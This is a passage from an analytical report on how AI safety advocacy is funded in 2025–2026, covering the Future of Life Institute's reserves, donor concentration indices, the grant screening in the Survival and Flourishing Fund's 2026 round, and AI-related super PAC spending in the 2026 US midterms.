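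The other five grants ranged from $129,000 to $550,000. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes them but doesn't give the amounts. One paid for a faith-based project in Utah on what AI means for human life, and another for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage and child welfare. Others supported reporting on big technology companies' ties to government and a fellowship that places people in European policy jobs. Several of these projects could reach religious or conservative audiences that the field's research institutes rarely do.

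The eight grants make up about a quarter of the $26.7 million. FLI says the list shows some of its institutional grants and many others went to people who answered its calls for proposals. The accounts show grants from a related organisation but none to one, which suggests that most of the other $19.6 million went to outside groups.

FLI may be moving its grants away from research. By November 2026 it had paused applications for its PhD fellowship while it reassessed the programme. Its only open programme was for people who make online content about AI, with priority for content on AI replacing workers, growing harm from advanced systems and loss of control.

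Counting FLI's own work also raises the estimate of advocacy's share of AI safety funding. Tristan Williams's figure of $20 million a year left out campaigns that FLI paid for itself. Adding all $17.6 million would bring the total to $37.6 million, or 4.7% of the $800 million he estimated for the whole field, while adding only the media spending would bring it to $25.8 million, or 3.2%. Neither total includes campaigns by other charities, such as PauseAI US.

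FLI's accounts don't cover everything its leaders do. Aguirre sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits with separate accounts, including Future of Life Europe and Future of Life Action and Research. FLI's tax return shows that Tegmark received $457,840 in 2024 from a related organisation and nothing from FLI itself.

### How long the money would last

At its 2025 rate of spending, FLI's own reserves would have lasted about five weeks. The Center for AI Policy also had five weeks of money left when it published its unsuccessful appeal, but FLI could expect more money from Lightcone, whose board consisted of FLI's directors.

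The next table adds Lightcone's estimated balance to FLI's net assets, assuming no investment returns after 2025. The last column shows how long the money would last if FLI stopped making grants and paid only for its own programmes and management.

| Lightcone's growth since 2022 | Estimated combined reserves | At full 2025 spending | Without grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $61 million | 16 months | 37 months |
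| 10% a year | $103 million | 27 months | 63 months |
| 20% a year | $154 million | 40 months | 95 months |

FLI can therefore plan several years ahead, but it cannot sustain its current pace of spending indefinitely. Its directors are spending down the endowment by giving away a third or more of its value each year. They may well think this is sensible if they expect the most important decisions about AI to come soon.

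The endowment also protects FLI from its main donor. When Buterin distanced himself from its campaigns in 2026, he had no grant to cancel, because he had given the money without conditions five years earlier. The current version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. In practice, that leaves a lot of power with the four people who sat on both boards.

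Replacing the money would be difficult. FLI doesn't accept donations from big technology companies, companies trying to build human-level AI, or governments. It has received more than 1,800 donations since it was founded, but in 2025 donors other than Lightcone gave a total of $36,821. That would have paid for one employee for less than three months at the Center for AI Policy's costs. FLI says it did little fundraising that year, so the total may reflect its limited effort more than how many people would give if asked.

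CAIS depends on a wider group of institutional donors. Its $12.6 million in assets would have covered 21 months of spending at the 2024 rate, less whatever was needed to pay its debts. Some of the money may also have been promised for work in later years.

According to Impala, no funder provided half or more of CAIS's revenue, and its largest grant in 2024 was a little over $1.9 million, or 19% of revenue. Losing a grant of that size would have hurt, but CAIS would have had time to look for another. Its donors may be less varied than they look, because two of the main funders Impala names, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust, manage donor-advised funds, and one person could have given through both.

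ARI had at most 19 months of spending in reserve at the end of 2024. The true figure was probably lower, because ARI was hiring its first staff and growing that year, so its monthly costs in December were probably above the average used here. With a donor as rich as the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a new grant could quickly have extended those reserves, but ARI would also be in trouble quickly if the fund withdrew its support.

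Groups that depend on small gifts are the most vulnerable to a shortfall, and figures for their reserves are the hardest to find. The closest example is the Center for AI Policy, which had enough money for five weeks, though it also had some large donors. At its cost of $160,000 per employee, a group that relied on $50 gifts would need 3,200 gifts a year for each employee. Volunteers reduce the need for paid staff, which is one reason a protest group can survive on a budget that would barely keep a lobbying office open.

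### How much the largest groups account for

The latest year with figures for FLI, CAIS and ARI is 2024. That year, FLI spent $10.1 million on its own programmes and management, CAIS spent $7.2 million and ARI spent at least $2.2 million. These figures exclude FLI's grants to avoid counting the same money again when the recipients spend it. FLI accounts for 52% of the total, and FLI and CAIS together account for 89%.

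These shares are too high for the whole field because they leave out the other ten groups. The next table shows how the result changes under different assumptions about those groups' combined spending, listed in the first column.

| Spending by the other ten groups | FLI's share | FLI and CAIS together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 89% |
| $10 million | 34% | 59% |
| $20 million | 26% | 44% |
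| $30 million | 20% | 35% |

Even if the missing groups spent an average of $2 million each, FLI and CAIS would account for 44% of the total. The calculation also counts all of CAIS's spending as advocacy, although much of its work is research and training researchers. If half of CAIS's budget went to research, FLI's share of spending by the three groups with available figures would rise from 52% to 64%.

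FLI probably became more dominant in 2025, when its spending on its own work nearly doubled to $19.5 million. The other groups would have needed to nearly double their budgets to keep its share from rising. ARI may have done so, if it did receive the $16.8 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and the money arrived that year.

FLI has also funded other groups, including Encode. Its $26.7 million in grants was more than the combined 2024 revenue of CAIS and ARI. If FLI ran out of money, the field would lose its largest campaigner and some of the smaller groups would lose a donor.

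### A comparison with gun policy

Gun policy is an older field, with national organisations and campaigns in many states. The Alliance for Gun Responsibility Foundation, the charity of a Washington State group, spent $1.95 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Alliance For Gun Responsibility Foundation*. FLI spent about five times as much on its own work that year, and ARI spent at least slightly more than the foundation.

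This comparison gives a rough idea of the size of individual groups, but not of which field is larger. A total for gun policy would also include the national organisations, the campaigns in other states and their separate lobbying arms. AI safety groups also spread their money over Congress, the states, Europe and international negotiations, while a state gun policy group can concentrate on one legislature.

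Organisations in established fields can also lack healthy reserves. The Alliance's foundation took in $1.6 million in 2024, less than it spent, and ended the year with $557,000 in assets and $706,000 in liabilities.

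## The main donors in 2025 and 2026 and how concentrated they are

Coefficient Giving gave about $409 million in 2025, almost nine times what the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the largest advocacy group, spent that year. Most of that money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The other funders on Manifund's list together gave about $157 million. Donors opened several new funds in 2026, but Moskovitz also began giving through two funds outside Coefficient, so the field has fewer independent donors than funds.

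### How the main funders choose

Coefficient mostly looks for groups to fund rather than waiting for them to apply. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 full-time staff there work on AI, and their grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. Coefficient supports some advocacy, such as the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which gets money from Coefficient's sister organisation, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, but it prefers to publicise other work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes nine kinds of grant that it considers successes. They include tests of whether AI models can help hackers, public data on AI progress, think-tank research and training courses, but not lobbying.

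The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has received most of its money from Jaan Tallinn. Part-time evaluators recommend how to spend it, using a method called the S-process. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve that shows how valuable each further dollar would be. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an SFF evaluator four times, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the participants then take turns, each giving to whichever applicant is highest on their own curves at that point.

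Suppose an evaluator has $1 million to allocate. She values a protest group's first $200,000 at 10 per dollar and its next $300,000 at 4. She values a think tank's first $600,000 at 6 per dollar and anything more at 3. The protest group gets the first $200,000, the think tank gets the next $600,000, and the protest group gets the last $200,000.

One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore get money for a group that the others wouldn't support, which helps controversial campaigns. SFF divides its evaluators into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. In 2024 the Main Track supplied $1.5 million of the $1.6 million that SFF gave to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, and the Fairness Track supplied nothing.

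Some evaluators are advocates themselves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares among that year's Main Track evaluators. Both lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has put policy and communications ahead of research since 2024. They know the work well, but they also help decide the income of groups that may compete with MIRI.

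Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, also uses the S-process. It is separate from the Lightcone Foundation, which holds FLI's money. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 that year can take part as a funder and choose which evaluators to follow. Funders pay up to 5% on top of their grants, of which 2% goes to the evaluators. The fifteen evaluators include Soares, Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems, so he will probably be sympathetic to campaigns for strict limits. Lightcone expected to give about $45 million in its first round but had published no list of grantees by 1 November.

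Longview Philanthropy advises donors who give at least $1 million a year and runs its own funds. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Its target for 2026 was $200 million, according to recruitment material it has since removed. One of its funds supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview doesn't publish most of its grants, so outsiders can't calculate how much goes to advocacy.

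The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is even more opaque. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, started it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps on behalf of several donors, and he runs it more or less alone. The fund says it has made over 150 grants. Manifund estimates that it has given $47 million in total, but can trace only 9% of that to specific grants.

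Two European funders have grown quickly. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs, and also gives to animal welfare. The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from well over a dozen donors and says none of them dominates. It refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. Its grantees include the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. Both funders seem, from what they publish, more interested in policy advice than in campaigns.

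The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller source of funding, closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-adjacent work. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, lists AI governance among its main interests but started with only about $1 million.

### The concentration index

The table below gives Manifund's figures in millions of dollars. The last row before the total combines Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund's platform and the Transformative AI Fund (including its predecessor).

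| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | | 100 | 5% |
| SFF | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AISTOF | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
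| Five smaller funders | 17 | 3% | 53 | 3% |
| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |

The concentration index for 2025, which is the sum of the donors' squared shares of funding, is about 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two equal donors. Coefficient's 72% share accounts for 0.52 of this, and all the other donors add 0.02. Based on plans for 2026, the index would fall to 0.33, equivalent to about three equal donors.

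These figures cover all AI safety work, most of which is research. Without the $85 million from Coefficient's general catastrophic risk fund, the 2025 index would be 0.48. FLI is missing from the table, and including its $26.7 million of grants would lower the original index from 0.54 to 0.50.

The fall in 2026 is less certain because it depends on plans. Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, and by mid-October its public lists showed about $287 million in grants for the year. A $160 million grant missing from those lists brings the total to about $447 million. If Coefficient gave only $500 million in 2026 and everyone else met their targets, the index would be about 0.21. The field would look healthier by this measure, even though groups had received half a billion dollars less than they expected.

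Other plans are just as uncertain. Astralis said it had "mobilized" over $60 million by August and would reach about $100 million by the end of the year, but its goal of making $100 million in grants was for 2027, so some of the money in its row may not have a recipient yet. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its causes. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that funding doesn't seem to have materialised.

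The OpenAI Foundation accounts for much of the apparent improvement. Without it, the index for 2026 would be 0.42.

### Moskovitz's money in other funds

Tallinn was SFF's only funder in 2025. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him for SFF's main round, which recommended $63.13 million in grants. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million, or 46% of the total. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone's first round, and perhaps $10 million over its first year.

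Adding the $29 million and the $5 million to Coefficient's planned $1 billion raises Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the 2026 total from 54% to 56%. Also combining Tallinn's planned $10 million for Lightcone with his SFF money raises the index from 0.33 to 0.35. The 56% figure slightly overstates the couple's share because it counts all of Coefficient's giving as theirs, and Coefficient has other donors.

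Some money is probably counted twice. In 2025 Coefficient granted BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot expects to give out $11 million itself in 2026. These sums are small next to $1 billion, so correcting for this would barely change the index.

The overlap matters far more to an individual group. A group that received $1 million from Coefficient and $1 million from SFF in 2025 had two independent donors. If it receives the same grants in 2026 and Moskovitz pays 46% of the SFF grant, he and Tuna supply $1.46 million of the $2 million, or 73%, although the group still lists the same two funders. SFF itself became less dependent on a single person, and its own concentration index fell from 1 to 0.50, but its grantees may have become more dependent on the field's largest donors.

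Lightcone doesn't fully solve this either, since both men were also funding its first round, and Soares and Mowshowitz have evaluated applications for both funds. Mowshowitz warns that new donors who rely on established regranting organisations will make correlated mistakes. The same could happen when different funds use the same evaluators. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men are heavily exposed to AI, so their fortunes may also rise and fall together.

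### Who pays for advocacy

None of these funders publishes a total for advocacy. SFF is among the more open, but its categories for the 2024 round don't separate campaigns from research. SFF recommended $19.4 million in that round and classified $15.0 million of it as AI. The CAIS Action Fund's $1.6 million was 8% of the $19.4 million, or 14% with the $1.1 million for CAIS itself, which does a lot of research.

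If those shares held in 2026, SFF's much larger round would include $5 million to $9 million for the same kind of work, and Moskovitz would pay nearly half of it. The range is based on two related grantees in one round, so it is only a rough guide.

The largest sums with a known source come from three fortunes.

| Recipient or activity | Amount | Year | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's own programmes | At most $17.6 million | 2025 | Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift |
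| ARI | $16.8 million | Undated | Open Philanthropy Action Fund, presumably Moskovitz and Tuna |
| CAIS Action Fund | $1.6 million | 2024 | SFF, with Tallinn's money |

On these figures, Buterin's gift supplied 49% of the money, Moskovitz and Tuna 47%, and Tallinn 4%, which gives a concentration index of 0.46. But FLI's programmes include work other than campaigns, and counting only the $5.8 million it spent on marketing and communications raises Moskovitz and Tuna's share to 69% and the index to 0.54.

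The amounts come from different years, so they don't add up to an annual total. They also leave out undisclosed gifts to 501(c)(4)s. Another $10 million from many small donors would lower the index from 0.46 to 0.28. But small gifts to FLI came to less than $40,000 in 2025, so I doubt that small donors give that much.

Advocacy funding seems about as concentrated as AI safety funding as a whole, but its donors are different. Buterin's old gift to FLI is a major source of advocacy money but doesn't appear in the table of funders. FLI's directors decide how to spend it, and Tallinn has been one of them, which gives him more influence over advocacy than his 4% share alone would give him.

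### Why Coefficient wants other donors

Coefficient Giving agrees that it provides too large a share of the field's funding and has asked others to give more. One reason it gives is that a conservative group benefits from donors whom people recognise as conservative, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Coefficient also finds promising groups that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, chooses not to fund, including some conservative groups that work on AI policy.

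Coefficient also admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI systems were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and it was glad that AISTOF had already funded some of this work. Another large donor can't prevent such mistakes, but it might make different ones and so fund work that Coefficient is slow to support.

Many of Coefficient's main grantees also want to get only a minority of their money from any one source. A group that limits each donor to half its budget has to raise $1 elsewhere for every $1 it takes from Good Ventures. If its limit is a third, it has to raise $2. Coefficient has sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage outside fundraising, and in 2025 SFF began promising to match outside gifts up to a fixed amount, for example at two to one.

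Limiting the share of a group's funding that comes from its largest donor protects the group if that donor leaves, but it also gives smaller donors power out of proportion to their gifts. For example, a group with a strict 50% limit might get $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from others. If a donor who gives $200,000 leaves, the group has to replace that money or turn down $200,000 from Good Ventures too, for a total loss of $400,000. Groups can avoid this by treating the limit as a long-term target, which is probably wiser for those with small reserves.

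Coefficient Giving says, without giving a calculation, that it can usually offer outside donors opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Part of this gap must come from Good Ventures' restrictions, because without them the foundation could fund the best of these opportunities itself and the gap would shrink.

Having more donors doesn't always mean more independent judgement. Coefficient advises over 20 individual donors on AI safety. They make their own decisions but hear about many of their options from the same staff, so a group that those staff rate poorly may lose several potential donors at once. Coefficient also refers donors to Longview and AISTOF, which advise people independently and might rate the same group differently.

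### SFF's 2026 round and its screening

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected its 2026 main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Most of the excess was in the Freedom Track, where SFF recommended $31.22 million against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. It recommended $13.49 million in the Main Track, within the $10 million to $20 million range given in its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026).

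The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often gives more than it plans to. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* covers five rounds from late 2022 to 2024, and all five exceeded their estimates. But a small group can't count on a share of the surplus when it budgets.

The larger sums strained the process. Mowshowitz says the evaluators had over 200 applications left after the first filter and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. He regularly spends much longer, and still felt short of time. Such quick readings may put new campaigns at a disadvantage to well-known research groups, because a campaign's value depends on political details that an evaluator would have to look up.

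To be sure of consideration, applicants first needed one of about 40 "speculators" to approve a small, fast grant. In earlier rounds, over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated had received such a grant. Persuading one speculator is easier than winning over a committee, but this process may still favour people with friends in the field.

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises the process, then blocked some applications that the evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty", delays and a backlash from some evaluators, according to Manifund. Applications had closed on 22 April, but SFF didn't publish its recommendations until 30 September.

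The company said it didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. For some of the disputed applications, it asked a panel of nine outside organisations for advice. SFF names four of them: CAIS, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research group FAR AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The panel members reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants and could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain.

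SFF says the panel has no power to approve or veto a grant, and that earlier messages were wrong to suggest it did. The panel's advice could still affect decisions. CAIS has a lobbying arm and has received SFF money, so applicants might reasonably worry about a rival reviewing their plans. But the people who best understand a risky campaign usually work for similar groups, and a panel with no connection to the field might judge it less well.

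A funder can also withdraw a grant after announcing it. On 3 October SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the AI safety researcher John Wentworth because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It had already paid him an earlier speculation grant. Grantees now know that their public comments can cost them SFF money they were expecting.

Funders have good reasons to screen grants: they don't have to pay for messages they consider harmful, and one campaign that encouraged violence could discredit all the other recipients. A rule against advocating violence is fairly easy to follow, but the rule about inflaming debate is much vaguer. A protest outside an AI company's office might look inflammatory to a think tank that wants meetings with the company, but ordinary to its organisers. Groups that can't tell what the rule forbids will probably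 avoid some activities that it allows.

A rejected AI safety group has few other large donors to try. It might have to turn to Coefficient, which has worried about the effects of publicity since 2016 and shares its main donor with SFF. Outsiders can't judge whether Survival and Flourishing Corp blocked the right applications unless it names them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to find other donors for groups it can't fully fund. After the 2025 round, its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed grants that evaluators would have made with a budget larger than Tallinn's $34.92 million. The list helps these groups only if other donors read it and trust SFF's evaluators, but it costs almost nothing to publish.

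### Critics who see coordination

Some critics think the shared donors show that the groups are following a common plan. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* describes calls for slower AI development as a "premeditated effort". Its evidence includes SFF and FLI's funding of Encode, which supported an open letter from AI company employees in July 2026.

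The funding is real, but it is weak evidence of a plan, because there are so few large donors that almost any two AI safety groups will have one in common, whether or not they have ever spoken to each other. Evidence that donors had told groups what to say, or when to say it, would be much stronger. The article also says that Tallinn leads FLI, when Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre do. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that other critics object to Moskovitz's foundation holding shares in Anthropic.

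Donors can shape the debate just by choosing whom to fund, as with the fellowships in Congress. This is a reasonable criticism of the field, and donors can answer it only by funding people they disagree with or making room for other donors.

### Donors from outside the circle

In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation, a large American foundation with no particular tie to effective altruism, announced $100 million over five years for work on the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). This followed $10 million in exploratory grants to institutions including Stanford's Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank. The new money will support think tanks, universities and civil society groups, partly to help US states and allied governments write rules.

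Hewlett's $20 million a year is about 2% of what Coefficient planned to give in 2026, and only part of it is for AI. A grant could still be valuable to a policy group that wants to depend less on Good Ventures, especially one that needs credibility with conservatives. But Hewlett says it wants to focus on practical, near-term security problems, so groups that campaign for a halt to superhuman AI probably won't get much from it.

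Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is a less promising source for advocacy groups. It gave $10 million for AI safety in 2025, but it focuses on academic research, and its wider programme also helps make AI systems more capable. Donors like this make the whole field's funding look less concentrated, but they don't give advocacy groups another funder to approach.

### Europe and China

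Three European funders, Macroscopic, Astralis and the Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund, expected to give about $210 million in 2026, or 11% of Manifund's total. Some of this money will go outside Europe, and Macroscopic's share includes money for causes other than AI. Tallinn is also European, though much of his money goes to American groups.

The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, or roughly €7 million to €17 million a year. It supports individuals and young organisations working on several risks from AI and on international agreements to control those risks. Its past grantees include Safe AI Germany and the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

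Astralis and Macroscopic also jointly offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on countries other than the US and China. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) argues that these countries could use their place in the chip supply chain to make AI safer, or act as neutral inspectors of an agreement. A group lobbying a European government could use this money without having to justify funding from an American billionaire.

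China has the private wealth to support a similar field but almost none of the funding. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites a Forbes count of 539 Chinese billionaires, worth a combined $2.2 trillion, and says that independent AI safety work there has "basically no money". It attributes this mainly to how Chinese philanthropy works rather than to a lack of interest in the risks.

China's Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Private money may support schools, hospitals and other state-approved causes, but the law leaves little room for a charity to set its own political agenda. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Many Chinese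 nonprofits received 80% to 90% of their money from abroad before that law, and the same share from domestic sources in the years after it.

Chinese donors can't easily fill the gap. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion for American charities. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total and individuals 22%, whereas individuals gave 67% of the American total. A technology company that depends on the government's goodwill is unlikely to fund a group that wants to restrict AI, so China lacks the kind of donor who made American AI safety groups possible.

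The Chinese state pays for safety work. Shanghai AI Lab has a programme for safe and trustworthy AI, and its head also chairs a working group that writes national AI safety standards. But the lab also builds AI models, and its safety researchers compete with that work for funding. They may be able to influence the rules from inside the government, which few American advocates can do, but they can't publicly campaign against the government.

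ChinaTalk's emphasis on money is more convincing for research than for advocacy. Foreign donors could pay for Chinese safety research through partners that the authorities accept, and Astralis already lists China among the places it wants to support. But those partners could not legally organise a Chinese version of PauseAI without the government's consent, however much money they had.

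## Industry lobbying and the 2026 US elections

American AI safety groups compete with some of the richest companies in the world, which spend several times as much on federal lobbying. In the 2026 congressional elections, though, the super PACs that favoured AI regulation outspent those that opposed it, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million as of 6 November (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). The largest pro-regulation network got a large part of its money from Anthropic, itself an AI company, so the contest wasn't simply between the industry and its critics.

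### Federal lobbying

Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, or about $5.6 million a month. Quartz reported the figure, which comes from a count by the campaign finance group Issue One. At that rate, nine days of lobbying spending equaled what the Center for AI Policy had needed to stay open for a year.

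If the companies kept up the same pace through December, they spent about $67 million on lobbying in 2025. That is roughly three to seven times the amount spent on US AI safety lobbying that year, which was probably between $10 million and $20 million. The companies' total includes lobbying on subjects such as privacy, competition and tax, so counting only their work on AI would narrow the gap. The estimate for safety groups also covers publicity and support staff, and the gap would widen if only their registered lobbying were counted.

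A proposed ban on state AI laws, backed by the industry's lobbyists, failed twice in Congress within five months in 2025. By then, some of the industry's investors were also trying to influence who was elected to Congress.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with a reported $100 million or more. It supports light regulation and a single federal AI law that would override state laws. It backs Democrats through one affiliate, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. It followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to defeat that industry's critics and help its allies in both parties.

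Much of the $100 million had been pledged but not yet paid. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* attributed half of it to the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and half to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The super PAC had raised a little over $50 million by the end of 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

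The group itself claimed much higher totals of $125 million raised in 2025, and $140 million with its affiliates by April 2026. These totals probably include pledges. Federal records show $50 million from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, and Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports another $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. These gifts have a concentration index of 0.33 if Andreessen and Horowitz count as separate donors, or 0.56 if they count as one because they run the same firm. AI safety advocacy, with estimates of 0.46 and 0.54, is about as dependent on a few rich people.

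The Brockmans had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after a revolt by OpenAI staff. Ron Conway, the investor whom supporters of SB 1047 had suspected of influencing Governor Newsom's veto, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter. Its attempt to work with both parties had caused trouble from the start. In 2025 a person familiar with Donald Trump's thinking told NBC News that hiring a Democratic strategist was "a slap in the face".

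*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network had spent $28.4 million on races by mid-October 2026 and still had over $20 million. After the election, a Bloomberg story, republished by NDTV Profit as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, put the network's spending at $54 million or more. Late advertising explains only a few million dollars of the difference.

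The $54 million spending figure fits the network's accounts better than the $28.4 million figure. The network received $75 million in known gifts, so spending $54 million would have left $21 million, and it ended the campaign with just over $20 million. The $28.4 million probably covers only reported spending for or against federal candidates. The rest could include staff, state races and Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that advertises for a national AI law. In Florida, for example, the super PAC spent over $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds as governor.

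Meta has concentrated on state politics. It funds super PACs in Texas and California and, along with Google, backs another that works on California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Totals for congressional races exclude this money, even though California and New York have adopted laws on advanced AI while federal bills have stalled.

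### The committees that favour regulation

Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, started Public First to counter Leading the Future. They initially aimed to raise $50 million, according to Financial Express' *AI companies pour millions into US politics ahead of mid-term elections*. The network's central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). It has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First PAC, which is bipartisan.

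Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026. According to Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, the company said it wanted to take part in the debate while governments were still working out their AI policies. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on 30 June that Anthropic hadn't given any more since then, so its donation made up a quarter of the $80 million the group said it had raised.

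By October, Anthropic had given Public First Action at least $40 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put Anthropic's share at half of the group's $80 million. But if the group already had $80 million in June, Anthropic's second $20 million would have raised the total to $100 million, and Anthropic's share would have been only 40%.

Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026, is more confrontational. It attacks candidates whom Leading the Future supports, hoping that politicians will come to see the industry's money as a liability. Its donors include AI company employees and teachers' unions. By mid-October it had raised $11.7 million through a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), according to the Axios article *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). It had spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the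 Future.

Some Democrats objected that Guardrails Alliance also opposed members of their own party and might help elect Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI. Another new super PAC, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of spending in October and targeted only Republicans. One of its leaders, Rob Flaherty, had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

| Network | Promised or planned | Raised | Spent |
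|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million (own claim) | At least $75 million | $28.4 million on races by mid-October; at least $54 million in all by November |
| Public First | $50 million (original goal) | $80 million by June (own figure) | Over $63 million (own figure) |
| Guardrails Alliance | No figure | $11.7 million by mid-October | $1.2 million against Leading the Future's candidates by mid-October |
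| Tomorrow Together | $4 million | No figure | No final figure |

Curi also reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties by mid-October. The total comes from an analysis whose author she doesn't name. It includes spending by Guardrails Alliance and donations by researchers, including one at OpenAI and one at Redwood Research. Any donations those researchers made directly to candidates wouldn't appear in counts of super PAC spending.

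The $48 million figure may also mix money raised with money spent. Curi gives only the amount that Guardrails Alliance had raised, $11.7 million, and most of that was apparently still unspent. If the analysis counted all of that amount, actual spending may have been closer to $38 million.

Leading the Future helped its opponents raise money by frightening some of these donors into giving. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he didn't want a rich and ruthless group to scare politicians into silence.

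### Public First Action's undisclosed donors

Public First Action wants AI companies to be more open about their work, and its website lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue. In spring 2026 Transformer criticised it for hiding its own donors. Anthropic, the nonprofit's only publicly named donor, had barred it from using Anthropic's first $20 million to influence federal elections. Transformer reasoned that the $5.5 million the nonprofit had passed to its super PACs must therefore have come from other donors, whom voters couldn't identify.

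The sums grew as the campaign went on. In the second quarter, Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from Public First PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). About three quarters of this money came through Public First Action, a nonprofit whose donors are mostly unknown. Public First PAC's donors are public and include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

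Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000 to the network's super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Such arrangements are common in Washington. Transformer also acknowledged that information about an AI model helps the public judge its dangers, while the names of campaign donors help prevent corruption. A group can therefore sincerely campaign for AI transparency without caring much about donor disclosure.

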